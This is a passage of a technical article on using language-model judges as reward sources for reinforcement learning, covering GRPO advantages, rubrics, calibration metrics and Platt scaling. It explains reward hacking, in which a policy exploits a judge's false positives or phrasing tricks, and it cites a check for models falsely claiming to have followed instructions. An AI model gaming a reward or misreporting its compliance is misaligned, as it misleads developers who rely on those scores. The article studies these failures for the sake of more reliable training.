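# Calibrated, reasoning, tool-using judge models as a source of reward

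## How a language model's judgment becomes a reward

In reinforcement learning, a language model (the policy) answers a prompt, a procedure gives the answer a numerical score (the reward), and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. In mathematics and programming, a script can supply the reward by comparing the final answer with the known solution or running the program against tests. No such script exists for a medical explanation, a literature review or a short story, so developers often ask a language model, called a judge, whether the answer meets stated requirements, and use its verdict as the reward. Papers also call the judge a verifier, grader or generative reward model.

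A judge model extends reinforcement learning to almost any task whose requirements someone can put into words. But the judge makes mistakes, and the training algorithm processes a mistaken reward in the same way as a correct one. How much a mistake matters depends on how the algorithm uses the reward.

### One training step

A common training algorithm is GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). At each training step, the policy writes a group of answers to each prompt. The answers differ because the policy picks each token (a word or a piece of one) partly at random. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) used 32 prompts per step and drew 8 answers to each, which gave 256 answers to score.

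Once each answer has its reward, the algorithm works out how far the answer lies above or below the rest of its group. This quantity is the advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of answer $i$, and $\bar{r}$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose four answers to one prompt receive rewards of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. The mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation is about 0.22, so the advantages are +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34.

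The algorithm then updates the policy by raising the probability of every token in answers with a positive advantage and lowering it in answers with a negative one. Advantages further from zero produce larger changes. Two limits keep a single step from changing the policy too much. The first caps the credit for changing a token's probability once the change passes a set ratio. The second, the KL term, is a penalty that grows as the policy's probabilities move away from those of a fixed reference copy. The policy then answers new prompts and the cycle repeats, often for hundreds of steps.

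Older methods such as PPO (proximal policy optimization), on which GRPO is based, train a second network, the value function, to predict the expected reward. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), a survey of reasoning models, points out that GRPO needs less memory because it doesn't use this network. GRPO instead compares each reward with the group's mean.

The baseline that rewards are compared with determines which reward errors do harm. When the baseline is the group's mean reward, scoring every answer in the group 0.1 too high does not change training, because the mean also rises by 0.1. But if the judge scores only the long answers 0.1 too high, the policy learns to write long answers.

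When all the answers in a group get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. This is common when exact checks are used on hard problems. In one of Agnihotri and Kapoor's runs on difficult mathematics, between 42% and 51% of the groups contained no correct answer. A check that returns only 0 or 1 gives every answer in such a group a 0, but a graded score could still distinguish a near miss from nonsense.

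Dividing by the standard deviation can turn small differences in reward into large differences in advantage. Suppose four answers receive 0.62, 0.61, 0.59 and 0.58. These scores are almost equal, and the differences may well be noise, yet the advantages are +1.26, +0.63, −0.63 and −1.26, nearly as large as in the first example. Some versions of the algorithm omit the division for reasons like this. Agnihotri and Kapoor omitted it to keep the reward on its own scale in the update. The method in the *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, also subtracts the group mean without dividing.

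### Answer keys, scalar reward models and judges

The simplest source of reward is a check that the final answer exactly matches a known correct one. Unit tests do the same job for code. These checks take little compute and are hard to dispute, but the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) names two limits. They work only where someone already has the answer or a precise specification, and many give feedback only at the end. A long derivation with one mistake near the end therefore gets the same zero reward as nonsense.

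A scalar reward model is a second network that reads a prompt and an answer and outputs one number, with no text. Its training data are pairs of answers in which one is marked as the better. The standard assumption, known as the Bradley-Terry model, ties the two scores to the probability that the first answer is preferable:

$$P(y_+ \succ y_- \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_+)}}{e^{r(x,y_+)} + e^{r(x,y_-)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_+) - r(x,y_-)\big)$$

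In this formula, $x$ is the prompt, $y_+$ the preferred answer, $y_-$ the rejected one, $r$ the network's score, and $\sigma$ the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible.

Agarwal, Abdelaziz and colleagues (2025) give a clear example of this construction in *ToolRM*. They took ordinary chat models of up to 14 billion parameters and replaced the layer that predicts the next token with a layer that has a single output. They then trained the models on 180,000 examples that compared correct tool calls with incorrect ones. (A tool call is a request that a language model writes to an outside program, such as a booking system or a search engine.) On the researchers' own benchmark of 1,500 cases, the resulting models beat general-purpose judges many times their size. It must have helped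 that the wrong answers in the benchmark and in the training data came from much the same procedure.

ToolRM is a reward model that grades other models' tool calls but runs no tools itself, so its name can be confusing. A tool-using judge, by contrast, executes code or searches the web while grading, and the answer it grades may be an essay with no tool calls.

The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 5 to every score for a given prompt doesn't change the predicted preferences. Because the zero point is arbitrary, Agarwal and colleagues added a penalty during training to keep the scores near zero. The arbitrary zero point also means that a scalar score is not a probability of being right, even after someone maps it to the range from 0 to 1. When Agnihotri and Kapoor did this with Skywork-Reward-V2, a scalar model trained on 26 million preference pairs,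 the scores implied a 90% success rate on a set of answers of which 47% were correct. The same model beat their own judge at picking the better of two answers on two preference benchmarks, so its scores are still useful for ranking answers.

A judge is a language model that can still read instructions. The developer gives it the prompt, the answer and a description of what to look for. The judge can write out its verdict, with or without an explanation, or the training program can read the verdict from the judge's next-token probabilities. If the judge puts 80% on "correct" and 20% on "incorrect" as its next word, the reward is 0.8. A judge doesn't strictly need preference data, and the developer can change the standard by editing a paragraph of text, whereas a scalar model would need new preference pairs and new training.

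According to Liu and colleagues, reward models that write out their judgments typically outperform scalar ones built on the same base model in some reasoning tasks, especially at selecting the best of several candidate answers. These models are also slower. Agnihotri and Kapoor list weaknesses of judge models reported in earlier work: overconfidence, sensitivity to the order of the options, and susceptibility to tricks as small as a single token.

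### Judging one answer, two or many

A pointwise judge scores one answer at a time, a pairwise judge picks the better of two, and a listwise judge ranks several together.

*MatrixReward* (2026) prompts a judge to compare two responses on a single dimension. The prompt specifies that the labels A and B carry no information and that length is not evidence of quality unless the dimension concerns length. The judge may return A, B or a tie, and a tie gives each response half a point. When the judge sees the pair in both orders, the program averages the two outcomes, which cancels any bias toward the first position. If a verdict is still unreadable after three attempts, every answer in the group gets the same neutral reward, so under the advantage formula the group has no effect on the update.

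Comparing answers avoids the need to define what a score of 0.7 means, and GRPO uses only the relative standing of answers within a group. But comparison takes more calls to the judge. Eight answers need eight pointwise calls, or 28 pairwise calls if every answer is compared with every other. *Tournament-GRPO* (2026) tested these options in training for long-form writing. Pointwise rewards led to an average overall score of 38.98, and full pairwise comparison led to 46.25. A tournament, in which answers compete over several rounds until only a few finalists remain, took 21 calls per prompt and scored 6.03 points higher than full pairwise comparison. This is one study of one kind of task, but the gap is large enough to explain why several developers have turned to comparisons.

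A comparison shows which answer in a group is best, but not whether that answer is good. The best of eight bad answers wins its group just as the best of eight excellent ones does.

### Criteria and rubrics

Whether an answer is good is hard to grade consistently, so many developers break the question into criteria. A criterion is one stated requirement that an answer either meets or does not, and a rubric is the weighted list of criteria for one task. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained on 12,519 medical and 19,806 science prompts, each with its own rubric.

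They write the reward as follows. Criterion $k$ has weight $w_k$, positive for a desirable property and negative for an undesirable one. The judge returns $g_k = 1$ if the criterion holds for the answer and $g_k = 0$ if it does not. Then

$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\, g_k \;+\; \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

An answer's score is the sum of the weights of the desirable properties it has and the undesirable properties it lacks. Dividing this score by the total weight of all the properties gives a reward between 0 and 1.

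Imagine a parent's question about a child with a fever, and a rubric of four criteria:

| Criterion | Weight | Judge's finding | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| States when to see a doctor | 5 | present | 5 |
| Explains how to keep the child hydrated | 3 | absent | 0 |
| Asks for the child's age | 2 | present | 2 |
| Recommends aspirin | −2 | absent | 2 |

The absolute values of the weights add up to 12, so the reward is (5 + 2 + 2)/12 = 0.75. An empty answer would still earn 2/12, about 0.17, because it doesn't recommend aspirin.

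A false positive occurs when the judge marks a criterion as met that the answer does not meet, or marks a wrong answer as correct. A false negative is the opposite mistake, such as marking a criterion as unmet when the answer meets it. In the fever example, a false positive on hydration raises the reward from 0.75 to 1.0, and a false negative on when to see a doctor lowers it to 0.33.

GRPO can magnify such an error. Suppose the policy writes eight answers that all deserve 0.75, and the judge wrongly credits one of them with the advice on hydration. That answer now has an advantage of +2.65 and each of the others has −0.38, so the only thing the policy can learn from this group is whatever misled the judge. The effect of a single accident fades over many steps, but a mistake that the judge makes every time a certain phrase appears leads to reward hacking, in which reward rises because of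 flaws in the reward and not because the answers improve.

Error rates vary widely between judges. Mahmoud and colleagues tested five candidate models against the majority vote of three frontier models, on answers to 1,000 medical prompts. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, wrongly credited a criterion in 4.8% of its verdicts and wrongly refused one in 3.2%. For GPT-4o-mini, an older and cheaper OpenAI model, the figures were 10.3% and 6.8%. Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model from Alibaba, credited nearly every criterion, with figures of 37.1% and 1.0%. Because the majority vote also comes from language models, these figures measure disagreement with stronger judges, and only indirectly measure error. In both medicine and science, all five candidates wrongly credited criteria more often than they wrongly refused them, which is the kind of error a policy can exploit to gain reward.

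### What developers of large models do

Companies already use judges of this kind to train their main models. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) finds rubric-like criteria in the technical reports on Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4, all large models from Chinese developers. The criteria for GLM-5 cover chat and role-playing, and include expressiveness, creativity and consistency over long dialogues. The survey adds that developers often document these practices only in part.

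*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training a set of specialist models with GRPO. Rules or test cases supply the reward for tasks that are easy to check. For all other tasks, DeepSeek has replaced scalar reward models with a judge that works from rubrics. The same network writes the answers and judges them, and reinforcement learning improves it at both. DeepSeek then merges more than ten specialists by training one final model to match their output probabilities, so behavior that the judge rewarded in a specialist can carry over to the final model.

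The company claims that this arrangement gives "highly robust scoring" and needs only a small set of human annotations, but it gives no error rate to support this. A model that grades its own answers may miss the same errors it made when writing them, and the company's description does not address this problem.

The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* describes a mix of reward sources. Exact checks cover mathematics, logic puzzles and code. A judge model assesses whether answers follow instructions that a program cannot verify, and an additional check looks for cases where the model falsely claims to have followed an instruction. A separate judge checks answers sentence by sentence for factual claims that the context does not support. For creative writing and open-ended questions, K2 compares its own answers in pairs against three sets of rubrics. One covers the general values that Moonshot wants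 in an assistant, another is meant to prevent reward hacking, and human annotators wrote the third for particular kinds of instruction.

Moonshot also keeps training K2's judge during the run, using the policy's answers to problems that have exact checks. It hopes that practice at telling right from wrong in mathematics will also improve the judge's decisions on matters of taste. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* describes this as the judge recalibrating its standards as the policy changes, but continual updating does not by itself make a judge calibrated in the strict sense. Strict calibration means that stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 80% of the answers scored 0.8 are correct.

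Moonshot's later model, Kimi K3, has 2.8 trillion parameters, which Kimi (2026) presents as a first for an open model. According to Agnihotri and Kapoor's summary of K3's technical report, an agentic judge (one that works through a task in several steps) writes a rubric for the task, then ranks the candidate answers in a tournament that compares them two at a time.

The developers have published little about calibration. According to Agnihotri and Kapoor, the reports on DeepSeek-V4, Kimi K2 and Kimi K3 do not say whether the judge's scores are calibrated, and the K2 report lists finer handling of calibrated uncertainty as future work. Both work for FuturixAI, which built the calibrated judge that their paper tests, so they have a reason to stress this gap. Part of the gap may result from how the judges are designed, since a judge that only picks winners gives no probability to compare with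 an observed frequency unless someone also prompts it for the probability that each pick is correct.

Researchers have tried to make judges more reliable in three ways. Some fine-tune the judge so that its scores match how often answers are correct and spread over the whole range instead of crowding at one end. Others have it reason in writing before scoring, expecting it to catch errors that a quick reading misses. A third proposal is to give the judge tools, since reading alone can miss errors. Agnihotri and Kapoor's judge, which read programs without running them, scored 487 programs above 0.9, but only 74% of those were correct. A judge with a code interpreter could have tested the programs on a few difficult inputs before scoring them.

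## What calibration and range mean for a judge's scores

A calibrated judge's scores match observed frequencies. To state this exactly, let $Y$ be 1 when an answer meets the criterion and 0 when it doesn't, and let $S$ be the judge's score. Calibration requires

$$P(Y = 1 \mid S = s) = s$$

for every score $s$ that the judge gives. Out of a thousand answers at 0.1, for instance, about 100 should meet the criterion.

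Calibration is a property of many scores taken together. Nobody can check a single score of 0.8, because the answer either meets the criterion or doesn't. A judge can also be calibrated without distinguishing good answers from bad ones. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) describes a model that always states a confidence of 0.7 and is right 70% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its scores would be worthless as a reward because every answer gets the same number. A judge therefore also needs range, which is how much of the scale its scores cover.

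Calibration also depends on whether the developer takes the score from the judge's next-token probabilities or from its written verdict. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that a model may be well calibrated in one and badly in the other. They add that instruction tuning and training on human feedback tend to damage calibration even when accuracy improves, and most judges are chat models that have gone through both. They found no calibration figures in the technical reports of nine recent model families, from GPT-5.5 to OLMo 3, so a developer who picks one of these models as a judge has to measure its calibration first.

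### An even chance, or half good

Suppose a judge gives a solution to a mathematics problem a score of 0.5. The score may be the judge's probability that the final answer is right. It may instead be a degree of correctness, given because the first half of the derivation is sound and the second half isn't, and the judge may be quite certain of this.

Only the probability can be calibrated against yes/no labels, because such labels have no value for "half right". If the labels record whether the final answer is correct, every half-right solution with a wrong final answer is labeled 0. A judge that gives all of these solutions 0.5 will look badly overconfident, even if it graded them carefully.

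Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, compared two ways of getting a score from a judge model. One prompts the judge for a rating from 1 to 10 and averages the possible ratings, weighted by their next-token probabilities. The other asks it whether the response is good and uses the probability of "yes". The strongest judges' averaged ratings reached correlations near 0.6 with five-point ratings from humans and GPT-4. The probabilities of "yes" correlated much less well, because most of them were close to 0 or 1. This is expected, since a judge that is sure a decent answer counts as good should give "yes" a probability near 1, which leaves almost no room to score an excellent answer higher.

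The same averaged rating can reflect different judgments. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, a post about fine-tuning a model to rate critiques of arguments in fields such as philosophy, points out that a model can arrive at 0.5 by placing equal probability on 0 and 1. A judge that is certain the critique is mediocre could also give 0.5. *Quantitative LLM Judges* (Sahoo, Karnuthala et al., 2025) presents one judge that treats human scores as real numbers and another that treats them as separate categories. The first minimizes squared error, so when 1 and 5 are equally likely, it predicts a score near 3. The second predicts a probability for each score, which distinguishes a confident 3 from an even split between 1 and 5.

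Some rewards mix probability and degree on purpose. For hard problems, Agnihotri and Kapoor used

$$r_{\text{step}} = p + (1-p)\cdot 0.5 \cdot g$$

where $p$ is the judge's probability that the final answer is correct and $g$ is the expected fraction of the steps that come before the first error. A solution with $p = 0.2$ and $g = 0.8$ earns 0.52. So does a solution with $p = 0.52$ and $g = 0$, which the judge thinks is slightly more likely right than wrong but which, if wrong, went wrong at once. This may well be a useful reward, but there is no frequency to compare the 0.52 with. Only $p$ can be calibrated.

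A rubric can keep the two apart. Each criterion is a yes/no question, so the judge can attach a probability to it, and the weighted total is a degree. For the fever rubric from the previous section, suppose the judge assigns a probability of 100% to three of the criteria and 50% to the one that requires the answer to explain how to keep the child hydrated. The expected reward is (5 + 1.5 + 2 + 2)/12 = 0.875. If the probabilities for the criteria are calibrated, the expected total is also right on average, even when the criteria tend to be met or missed together, because the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations.

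### Whose verdict counts as the truth

Measuring calibration requires knowing whether $Y$ is 1 or 0. In mathematics, an answer key provides this. But answer keys exist mostly for tasks that don't need a judge, so a developer who measures a judge's calibration on mathematics and then uses the judge on essays is assuming that it is calibrated on essays too.

The usual authority on essays and medical advice is a human expert, and experts disagree. If half of qualified doctors would call an explanation clear enough for a patient, the calibrated score is 0.5, and more knowledge would not change it. Standard measures treat this uncertainty, which lies in the question, the same as uncertainty that more training or better retrieval could remove, but Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense separate the two.

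Trained human raters can share a standard of severity. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of models that grade essays, used sets of essays that two trained people had each scored. On average, the two raters in each set differed in severity by only 0.7–1.0% of the score range, while the language models' severity on the same sets was spread over 15–33% of the range.

A panel of models costs less than experts, and Mahmoud and colleagues' error rates for judges rest on such a panel. *CalibratedRubric* (2026) proposes a method that needs no human labels. It uses how often several judges agree on a criterion to estimate how reliably that criterion can be judged. The paper acknowledges that agreement between only two judges gives no independent signal of this reliability. Adding judges helps with errors they make separately, but not with errors they share. If the same confident phrasing leads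 every model on the panel to the same wrong verdict, the panel will be unanimous and the judge under test will look calibrated.

### Three measures on ten answers

Suppose a judge scores ten answers, and an answer key shows that five are correct.

| Judge's score | Answers | Correct | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| 0.7 | 4 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 0.3 | 2 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.30 |

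Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the answers into bins by score, takes the gap between the mean score and the share correct in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of answers:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}\,\big|\,\text{share correct}_m - \text{mean score}_m\big| = 0.4(0.15) + 0.4(0.20) + 0.2(0.30) = 0.20$$

The judge's scores are on average 0.20 too high.

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between each score $s_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, and lower is better:

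$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (s_i - y_i)^2$$

A correct answer at 0.9 adds 0.01 to the sum, while the wrong answer at 0.9 adds 0.81. The sum over all ten answers is 2.18, so the Brier score is 0.218.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting a tie as half. Five correct and five wrong answers make 25 pairs. Each of the three correct answers scored 0.9 ties with one wrong answer and beats four, so it earns 4.5 points. Each of the two correct answers scored 0.7 loses to one wrong answer, ties with two and beats two, so it earns 3. The total is 19.5 out of 25, so AUROC is 0.78.

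The next table compares this judge with three others on the same ten answers, using bins of width 0.1.

| Judge | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge above | 0.20 | 0.218 | 0.78 |
| Always gives 0.5 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.50 |
| Gives 0.99 to correct answers, 0.95 to wrong ones | 0.47 | 0.451 | 1.00 |
| The judge above, with 0.75, 0.5 and 0 in place of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.3 | 0 | 0.175 | 0.78 |

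The judge that always gives 0.5 has the best possible ECE but can't distinguish between answers. The third judge never ranks a wrong answer above a correct one, but anyone who read its scores as probabilities would believe that nearly every answer is right. The last row replaces each of the first judge's scores with the share of answers at that score that were correct. This removes the calibration error and leaves AUROC unchanged, because the answers stay in the same order. In practice, the correction has to be fitted on separate labeled answers, since fitting it to the same ten would overstate how well it works.

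A judge can also rank answers well but be badly calibrated in real training runs. When Agnihotri and Kapoor trained a policy only on problems that it mostly failed, their judge still separated correct from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.89, but its mean score was 0.28 when only 17% of the answers were correct.

A second weakness of ECE is that it depends on the choice of bins. *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (2026) uses ten bins of equal width, as do Agnihotri and Kapoor. A judge that gives 0.52 to five correct answers and 0.58 to five wrong ones scores every wrong answer above every correct one. But all ten scores fall in the bin from 0.5 to 0.6, where the mean score is 0.55 and the share correct is 0.5, so the judge's ECE is only 0.05. With bins narrow enough to separate the two scores, it would be 0.53.

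The Brier score avoids both problems because it is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a judge gets the best expected score by stating what it really believes. If the true chance is $p$ and the judge states $q$, the expected penalty is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The second term doesn't depend on the judge at all, and the first is smallest when $q = p$.

A judge that always states the overall success rate gives a baseline Brier score. The Brier skill score is the fraction of that baseline penalty that the judge being tested removes. For the judge in the example it is 1 − 0.218/0.25, or about 0.13, and after the correction it rises to 0.30. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), which grades documents against rubrics, reports a skill score of 0.814 for its predictions of which criteria a document passes. The outcomes in this comparison are the judge's own answers about each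 criterion, so the very high score means that the method predicts the judge well, but the judge may still be wrong about the document.

The Brier score depends on both calibration and range. For a calibrated judge, it equals the baseline penalty minus the variance of the judge's scores. The corrected scores in the example have a variance of 0.075, so their Brier score is 0.25 − 0.075 = 0.175. Among calibrated judges, the one with the most widely spread scores therefore has the best Brier score. For a judge that isn't calibrated, the Brier score also includes the average squared gap between score and frequency. This gap was 0.043 before the correction, which gives 0.175 + 0.043 = 0.218. Forecasters call the gap term "reliability" and the term for the spread of the frequencies "resolution".

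### Bunching, leniency and ties

A calibrated judge can spread its scores only as far as it can tell answers apart. A judge with little evidence should therefore keep its scores near the overall success rate, and forcing it to use the whole scale would make it overconfident. But judges often use much less of the scale than their ability to tell answers apart would allow.

Girrbach and colleagues asked twelve judge models to rate responses to 5,000 prompts, one response at a time. Each prompt had two responses, one of which GPT-4 had preferred. The preferred responses nearly always scored high, often above 8 out of 10, but two of the 70-billion-parameter judges also gave the rejected responses average scores between 7 and 8. The researchers suggest that most responses seem strong when a judge has nothing to compare them with.

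This bunching produces ties. On a five-point scale, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 scored the preferred response higher in 50.1% of pairs and lower in 7.4%, leaving 42.5% tied. The 20-billion-parameter InternLM2.5 tied on 69% of pairs.

A finer scale reduces ties but can't supply knowledge the judge lacks. With a ten-point scale instead of a five-point one, Llama's share of correct orderings rose by 11.1 percentage points and its share of wrong ones by 4.3. For InternLM2.5, the smaller model, the correct share rose by 17.4 points and the wrong share by 17.8, which is about what breaking ties at random would produce.

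The finer scale may still help in training. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) compared true/false verdicts with ratings from 0 to 10 as rewards. The ratings led to fewer tied responses in all eight settings and fewer fully tied groups in seven. Policies trained on ratings had a modest advantage, with the higher mean test score in 10 of 16 comparisons.

Scores can also cluster near the middle of the scale. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) cites several studies in which language models avoided the extremes. *LLM Judges as Raters* reports a similar pattern for essays from ENEM, Brazil's school-leaving exam, which are scored out of 1,000. On average, the LLM judges scored the weakest fifth of essays 62 points higher than humans did and the strongest fifth 216 points lower.

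One measure of this compression is how far the judge's score moves, on average, when the human score moves by one point. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), it moved by 0.29 to 0.44 points, depending on the judge. A calibrated judge with imperfect information would also move by less than one point, so a figure below 1 does not prove a fault. But by the paper's estimate, a judge only as noisy as a single human rater would have moved by more than 0.50 points.

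A lenient judge shifts scores upward. *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026) compared the scores of five frontier models with those of human subject-matter experts and found that four of the models were too generous. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 3.3 points above the experts and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 6.1 above, while GPT-5.4 scored 1.1 below. Most of the rubric's criteria described errors, so the generous judges were overlooking mistakes.

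Judges can be too lenient or too harsh. On the ENEM essays, one judge's scores were 30 points above the human scores and another's were 189 points below. Rank statistics such as AUROC don't measure this kind of gap, because adding the same amount to every score doesn't change their order.

A judge can also be more lenient toward one kind of text than another. In *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, the test data included critiques that a human expert had rated 0.1 or lower. Before any fine-tuning, the judge gave 0.9 or more to 29% of those written by models and 10% of those written by people. The samples are small (58 and 42 critiques), and judge models had helped filter the model-written ones, which probably favored critiques that such judges overrate. Still, a policy is also a model, so its bad answers are likely to resemble the model-written critiques, which this judge overrated more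 often.

### What GRPO does with the scores

Whether these faults do any harm in training depends on the advantage formula. Suppose one judge gives a group of answers the scores $r_i$, and a second judge gives $r_i' = a r_i + b$ with $a > 0$. The second judge's mean is $a\bar{r} + b$ and its standard deviation is $as$, so

$$A_i' = \frac{(a r_i + b) - (a\bar{r} + b)}{a s} = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s} = A_i$$

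Neither constant has any effect, even if $a$ and $b$ differ from prompt to prompt. Scores that all lie between 0.60 and 0.64 train the policy exactly as they would if stretched over the whole scale, and a uniformly severe judge works as well as a uniformly lenient one. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) applies the same algebra to a reward that combines a judge's score for a piece of reasoning with the outcome of executing it. If the judge gives every answer in the group the same score, the ranking depends only on the execution outcomes.

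Nonlinear rescaling, by contrast, can change the advantages. Scores of 0, 0.5 and 1 give advantages of −1.22, 0 and +1.22. Squaring the scores keeps their order, but the advantages become −0.98, −0.39 and +1.37, so training now discourages the middle answer. Many calibration methods rescale scores nonlinearly, so they can change what the policy learns even when they preserve every ranking.

When every answer in a group gets the same score, every advantage is zero and the group contributes no gradient. With 0/1 rewards, how often this happens depends on the problem's difficulty. If the policy solves a problem with probability $p$, all $G$ answers get the same score with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$. For eight answers, that is under 1% at $p = 0.5$ but 66% at $p = 0.05$. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, calculated from the solve rates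 of 215,608 mathematics problems that 44% of groups of eight would be fully tied.

The opposite problem arises when a group is almost tied. Let seven answers score $c$ and one score $c + \delta$. The mean is $c + \delta/8$, so the odd one out lies $7\delta/8$ above it and the others lie $\delta/8$ below. The standard deviation is $\sqrt{7}\,\delta/8$. The advantage of the odd one out is therefore

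$$A = \frac{7\delta/8}{\sqrt{7}\,\delta/8} = \sqrt{7} \approx 2.65$$

The difference $\delta$ has cancelled. One answer at 0.51 among seven at 0.50 gets the same advantage as one at 1 among seven at 0. (Programs usually add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, but it matters only when $\delta$ is about as tiny.)

This amplification is welcome if the difference of 0.01 is real, but often it isn't. When Girrbach and colleagues had each judge rate the same response ten times, individual ratings from the steadiest models matched the most common rating only 70–80% of the time, and those from some judges matched it only 40–50% of the time. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) models a reward as true quality plus noise with variance $\tau^2$. The formula then divides by roughly $\sqrt{\text{Var(quality)} + \tau^2}$, so when the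 answers are about equally good, it scales the noise up to the size of a real difference in quality. According to *RAGEN-2* (2026), if the noise stays the same, the minimum error in a prompt's gradient is inversely proportional to the variance of its rewards. Cutting the standard deviation of the scores to a tenth would therefore raise that minimum a hundredfold.

When a judge's scores bunch near the top of the scale, the errors from rounding to whole points and random variation between runs don't shrink with them, so real differences can end up smaller than the noise. If the scores and their noise shrank together, the algebra above shows that nothing would change. This loss of signal is also common. In Agnihotri and Kapoor's main experiment, the eight answers were all right or all wrong in 57% of the groups, so differences in the judge's score within those groups carried no information about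 which answers were correct.

### Dropping the division

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposes Dr. GRPO, a variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the advantage is $r_i - \bar{r}$. The shift $b$ still cancels but the factor $a$ doesn't, so the advantage now depends on the size of the differences between scores.

| Eight scores | Advantage of the top answer, with division | Without division |
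|---|---|---|
| One at 1, seven at 0 | 2.65 | 0.875 |
| One at 0.51, seven at 0.50 | 2.65 | 0.00875 |
| All at 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

A near-tie now has a hundredth of the influence of a clear win, which is desirable if small differences are mostly noise. But how the judge uses the scale now matters. If it compresses all its scores to a tenth of their proper spread, the reward is ten times weaker relative to the KL term that keeps the policy near its reference copy. If it compresses scores on essays but not on code, the policy learns mostly from code. Scores therefore have to mean the same thing across prompts, and calibration is one way to achieve that.

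Dropping the division also shifts weight between easy and hard prompts. For 0/1 rewards, Bay and Yearick prove that the size of a prompt's update is proportional to the group's standard deviation under GRPO and to its square under Dr. GRPO. With eight answers, a group with one success therefore produces an update 66% as large as an evenly split group's under GRPO, and 44% as large under Dr. GRPO. Liu, Chen and colleagues regard the extra weight that GRPO gives to very hard and very easy questions as a bias, but a developer who wants the policy to learn from rare successes might prefer to keep that weight.

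A compromise is to divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) describes a recommender system whose reward is the fraction of people who named a suggested item. Under per-group division, an item named by one person in 40 can get the same advantage as one named by all 40. In one run with per-group division, the policy drifted so far from its reference copy that training broke down, though another run with a length control was stable. With batch-level division, the same reward kept improving the policy. Per-group division still gave better results on one of the models, so the breakdown is a worst case rather than the usual result.

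In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, leaving out the division raised the policy's win rate in creative writing from 61.1% to 68.1% when the reward came from a scalar reward model, whose scores are finely graded and noisy. It made little difference in mathematics, where the reward was an exact 0/1 check. The experiment did not use a judge as the reward, but a judge that gives graded scores is more like the scalar model than the exact check, so the creative writing result is probably the better guide for judges.

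The division does more specific harm when the model being trained has to state probabilities itself. *AlphaBet* (2026) trained a model to forecast events with a proper scoring rule as the reward, both with and without the division. With the division, the probabilities got steadily worse over training and became too extreme, while accuracy stayed about the same.

A group of two forecasts shows how this can happen. Suppose an event has a 70% chance, and the model outputs 0.70 once and 0.75 once. If the event happens, 0.75 has the better Brier score by 0.0275, and if it doesn't, 0.70 is better by 0.0725. On average 0.70 scores better, as it should under a proper scoring rule. But dividing by the standard deviation gives the better forecast +1 and the worse one −1, whatever the margin. The forecast of 0.75 then gets +1 70% of the time, as would any higher forecast paired with a lower one, so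 training pushes the model toward certainty. A developer who uses GRPO to train a judge to output calibrated probabilities faces the same problem.

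## Training a judge to give calibrated, well-spread scores

A developer can leave the judge as it is and convert each of its scores into a better one, fine-tune the judge on expert ratings, or train it by reinforcement learning with a reward for accurate probabilities. The last two methods take more labels and computing power, but they can teach the judge to tell apart answers that it used to score alike, which converting scores can't do.

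### Correcting the scores afterwards

The best-known conversion is Platt scaling, which John Platt proposed in 1999 for an older kind of classifier. It turns the judge's probability $s$ into log-odds, stretches and shifts them, and turns the result back into a probability:

$$q = \sigma\!\left(a \log\frac{s}{1-s} + b\right)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, as in the Bradley-Terry model. The developer collects scored answers with known verdicts and picks the $a$ and $b$ that make those verdicts most probable. An overconfident judge gets an $a$ below 1, which pulls its scores toward the middle. A lenient judge gets a negative $b$, which lowers all of them.

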